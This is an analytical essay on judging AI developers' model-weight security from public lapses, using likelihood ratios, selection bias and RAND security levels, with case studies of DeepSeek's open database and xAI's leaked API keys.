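Security researchers are more likely to examine famous companies. Wiz examined DeepSeek as the company "made waves", and later chose companies from a ranking of prominent firms. Suppose that two developers each have a 60% chance of having an open database, and that researchers have a 90% chance of examining the famous one and a 10% chance of examining the obscure one. If they find any open database at a developer they examine, the famous developer has a 54% chance of a public lapse and the obscure one has a 6% chance. The famous developer would then appear nine times as likely to make mistakes, even though the two developers' security is identical.

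This distorts comparisons between developers more than it distorts a judgement about one of them. If researchers would have examined DeepSeek just as closely whether its weight security was weak or strong, their attention multiplies the probability of finding a lapse by the same factor in both cases, so the likelihood ratio doesn't change.

The ratio does change if famous developers tend to have better weight security, as they might if they have more money to spend on it. In the example of the common leak, if researchers examine 80% of strong developers but only 40% of weak ones, a strong developer has a 44% chance of a known leak and a weak one has a 30% chance. For an observer who ignored fame, a known leak would then lower the chance that a developer is weak from 50% to 41%. These rates are invented, but they show that known lapses could be more common among developers with better weight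 security.

Publishing more code also gives researchers more to search. If each project on GitHub had an independent 2% chance of containing a leaked key, a company with 10 projects would have an 18% chance of at least one leak, and a company with 100 would have an 87% chance. A developer that publishes nothing avoids most of this risk without being any more careful. Some risk remains because Wiz also searched employees' personal accounts, and a larger staff has more of these accounts.

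A developer that pays outsiders to report faults will also hear about more of them than one that ignores such reports, and some of the reports will become public. RAND lists these rewards among the controls for SL2, so a fault found this way is partly a sign of good practice.

Disclosure rules differ between countries, and organisations often announce breaches only when they have to. About 65% of the reports in the Verizon collection that Liu and colleagues used came from the United States, but that share probably reflects American reporting laws and the collection's English-language sources as well as the number of attacks. Comparing American and Chinese developers by their public incidents would have the same problem.

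A single researcher can significantly change vulnerability statistics. Jericho's *Buying Into the Bias* (2013) summarises a talk with Steve Christey, an editor of a widely used public list of software flaws, that gave examples of this. According to Black Hat's *Buying into the Bias* (2013), people often misuse such statistics to decide which of several competing products is the most secure. AI developers have far fewer known lapses than there are flaws on such lists, so one researcher can affect a company's record even more.

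### When two lapses count as one

If two lapses are independent and each has a ratio of 3, the observer can multiply the ratios, which raises an even chance of weak weight security to 9 to 1, or 90%. But if an engineer copied the same faulty settings to two databases, the second was bound to be open once the first was, whether the developer's weight security was weak or strong. The second lapse then has a ratio of 1, and the estimate should stay at 75%, where the first lapse put it.

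Most pairs of lapses fall in between. The ratio for the second lapse should be how much more likely it is at a weak developer than at a strong one, given that both have had the first. If that ratio were 1.5, the two lapses together would raise the chance that a developer is weak from 50% to 82%.

NowSecure found several faults in DeepSeek's iPhone app, but the same small team may have been responsible for all of them, so together they are little more evidence than a single fault. Anthropic's open file store and its leak of Claude Code involved different tools and probably different staff, which makes them more independent evidence. News coverage can also cause double counting when several articles report the same open database.

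Suppose security culture is the only link between a developer's lapses and its weight security, as in the correlation model used earlier. Suppose also that half of developers have a poor culture, and that 90% of those leak keys and 70% have weak weight security. Among the rest, 40% leak keys and 30% have weak weight security. These invented figures give the same leak rates as the first worked example: 75% among developers with weak weight security and 55% among those with strong weight security.

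If one developer has ten separate leaks that are independent given its culture, they should raise an even chance of weakness to 70%. Ten leaks make it almost certain that the culture is poor, but 30% of developers with a poor culture still guard their weights well, and further leaks can't help us tell whether this is one of them. Multiplying together ten ratios of 1.36 would give a ratio of about 22 and wrongly raise the chance to 96%. Only evidence that bears more directly on the weights can raise the estimate above 70%.

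### How much does a clean record show?

If finding a lapse should raise our estimate of the chance that a company's weight security is weak, finding none should lower it. How much it should fall depends on how common such lapses are and how thoroughly anyone has looked for them.

When a type of leak is common, finding no leak can change the estimate more than finding one. In the first example, 25% of weak developers and 45% of strong ones have not leaked a key. If a thorough search found no leak, the estimated chance that a developer is weak would fall from 50% to 36%, whereas a leak would raise it only to 58%. But observers rarely know whether anyone has searched thoroughly. If researchers had examined only one developer in five, 85% of weak developers and 89% of strong ones would have no known leak, so the lack of a known leak would lower the estimate only from 50% to 49%.

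When a kind of lapse is rare, a clean record is weak evidence of good security, even after a perfect search. In the second example, 85% of weak developers and 95% of strong ones have never had the graver lapse, so its absence lowers the chance that a developer is weak only from 50% to 47%. Google DeepMind's lack of a prominent lapse is therefore only slightly reassuring, unless someone has searched its systems as closely as Wiz searched GitHub.

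Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that an observer can learn that a system is insecure by watching it fail, but no observation can show that it will never fail. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident. The password might have been strong enough, or perhaps nobody had tried to guess it. Similarly, a developer's weights may never have leaked because their protection was strong enough or because nobody had tried to steal them.

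### What can a fault on a route to the weights rule out?

Herley also distinguishes the goal of avoiding every bad outcome, which an observer can never confirm has been met, from a list of stated requirements, which an observer can check. RAND's benchmarks are closer to a list of requirements, and some are specific enough for one observation to show that a developer doesn't meet them. For example, SL2 requires that weights stay on servers and never on laptops. If someone finds a current model's weights on a researcher's laptop, the developer doesn't meet that requirement, however good its other controls are.

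A leaked credential could do the same for SL3, where nobody can make a full copy of the weights without several people's approval. If a stranger could download a developer's main model with one published token, that control was missing or did not work. Suppose this fault occurs at 10% of developers below SL3 and, because some reports are mistaken, appears to occur at 0.1% of those that meet it. The likelihood ratio is then 100, which would raise the probability that the developer falls short of SL3 from 50% to 99%.

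A fault elsewhere can't have a ratio that high, because strong developers will have such faults fairly often too. A developer at SL5 could still publish a key to its marketing site, since the controls around its weights wouldn't prevent that mistake.

The Hugging Face token that Wiz found from an unnamed company very probably gave access to weights, but how much the leak shows about the company's weight security depends on which models were exposed. A developer may reasonably apply RAND's stricter controls only to its most valuable models. If the 1,000 private models were small experiments, the leak is compatible with strong protection for the company's best model. If that model was among them, the leak rules out SL3 for the time that the token worked, but not for later, because the company could have repaired the fault and moved its models.

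Failing a benchmark also doesn't prove that someone will steal the weights. Herley points out that no observation can refute a claim that a security measure is necessary, because we can never be certain that a system without it will stay secure. A developer that doesn't limit outgoing data might keep its weights safe for years, although they would be easier to steal.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. By that standard, a developer's claim to protect its weights at SL3 should be specific enough for outsiders to know what would refute it. xAI's statement that it can stop motivated non-state thieves would be more useful if xAI named the controls meant to stop them.

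### Signs that a lapse is more serious

Most of the lapses people argue about fall between a leaked key to a marketing site and a leaked token that gives access to the weights. Five features make such a lapse more informative about weight security, because each is harder to explain if the developer protects its weights well.

- **Shared credentials.** The exposed login, key or account also works on internal systems, as the login to OpenAI's help forum did. The fault may then be a step towards the weights.
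- **Access to model storage.** The exposed system can read weight files. This matters more than being able to send a model questions.
- **Long duration.** The fault stayed open for weeks or months, so routine checks either did not exist or missed it repeatedly.
- **Late detection.** An outsider noticed before the developer did, or the developer failed to act on a warning. A weight thief would benefit from the same poor monitoring.
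- **Recurrence after a repair.** The developer knew about the problem, said or implied that it had fixed it, and then had it again. Bad luck is a poorer explanation the second time.

Liu and colleagues' data offer some support for considering how long lapses last and how often they recur. Their classifier used as many features to measure how long and how often an organisation's machines sent malicious traffic as to measure how many machines did so. The duration and frequency features had a combined importance of 0.177, compared with 0.083 for the features that counted machines. Victims also tended to have longer bad periods. The comparison with AI developers' lapses is loose because these features measured malicious traffic rather than leaked keys.

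The list deliberately omits the size of a leak. A million exposed chat logs harm far more people than one exposed password, but the password could be much better evidence of how well a company protects its weights.

#### DeepSeek's database

DeepSeek's open database has two of the five features at most. DeepSeek's own monitoring had apparently missed an obvious fault that Wiz found quickly. The keys in the database's logs might also have opened other internal systems. Wiz reached the database through two web addresses, one beginning with "dev" and the other with "oauth2callback", a name for the step that returns users to a site after they log in. The names suggest that the machine was connected with development and logins, which makes a shared credential more plausible but doesn't show that there was one.

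The other three features are absent or unknown. No one has shown that the open database gave access to model storage, and it is unclear how long the database was open. DeepSeek closed it promptly, and no one has reported a second open database. The faults in its iPhone app became public a week later, but they were of a different kind, and DeepSeek had not promised to fix them.

A likelihood ratio of about 2 seems reasonable for this lapse, though that is a judgement. It would raise a 50% chance that DeepSeek falls short of SL2 to 67%. Leaving a database open with full control and no password is more serious than leaking one key, but DeepSeek fixed it quickly, which counts in its favour.

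#### xAI's keys

The key that an xAI employee published in March 2025 stayed valid for almost two months, so this lapse clearly lasted a long time and was detected late. According to GitGuardian, its automated warning went to the person who had published the code, and it sent hundreds of similar emails to other developers. xAI's security team may never have seen the warning, which makes the delay look slightly better. The response looks worse, because GitGuardian spent hours looking for an address when it tried to reach that team at the end of April. xAI's website lacked the standard file that tells researchers whom to contact, and the file on the website of its sister company X had expired in January 2024. xAI eventually revoked the key without telling GitGuardian.

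GitGuardian also says that such leaks happen to every company and that it doesn't blame xAI for this one. That fits the low ratio in the first worked example.

On 13 July 2025 an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency, a US government body, published another key to xAI's models. Krebs on Security reported that it gave access to at least 52 models, one of which xAI had created four days earlier. The employee, or someone acting for them, removed the code soon after a warning from Philippe Caturegli, who had also drawn attention to the first key, but the key still worked when the article appeared. Caturegli called the repetition a sign of "deeper negligence and a broken security culture".

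That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. The person who published the second key had previously worked for several of Elon Musk's companies but worked for the government at the time, so the mistake is weak evidence about the habits of xAI's current staff. The person who leaked the first key was probably a member of xAI's technical staff. The July article describes that person as a government employee too, but Krebs on Security had identified them as xAI technical staff in May, and GitGuardian traced the key to an xAI email address.

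Both times, xAI failed to disable the exposed key promptly, which is the company's responsibility no matter who publishes the key. xAI had not publicly promised to fix the problem after the first leak, but the wide coverage gave it good reason to fix it. But GitGuardian's scanner and Caturegli were involved in finding or publicising both keys, and another developer might have leaked just as many without attracting the same attention.

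Neither of xAI's leaked keys is known to have given access to stored weights or to any system beyond the models' public interface. If the first leak has a likelihood ratio of 2, the pair might have a ratio of 3 rather than 4, because both leaks arose partly from the same poor handling of keys. An even chance that xAI fell short of SL2 in mid-2025 would then rise to 75%, compared with 67% for DeepSeek. That gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the ratios, and it could be reversed by evidence that a key in DeepSeek's logs had given access to its unreleased models, which would count for far more than xAI's two leaks together.
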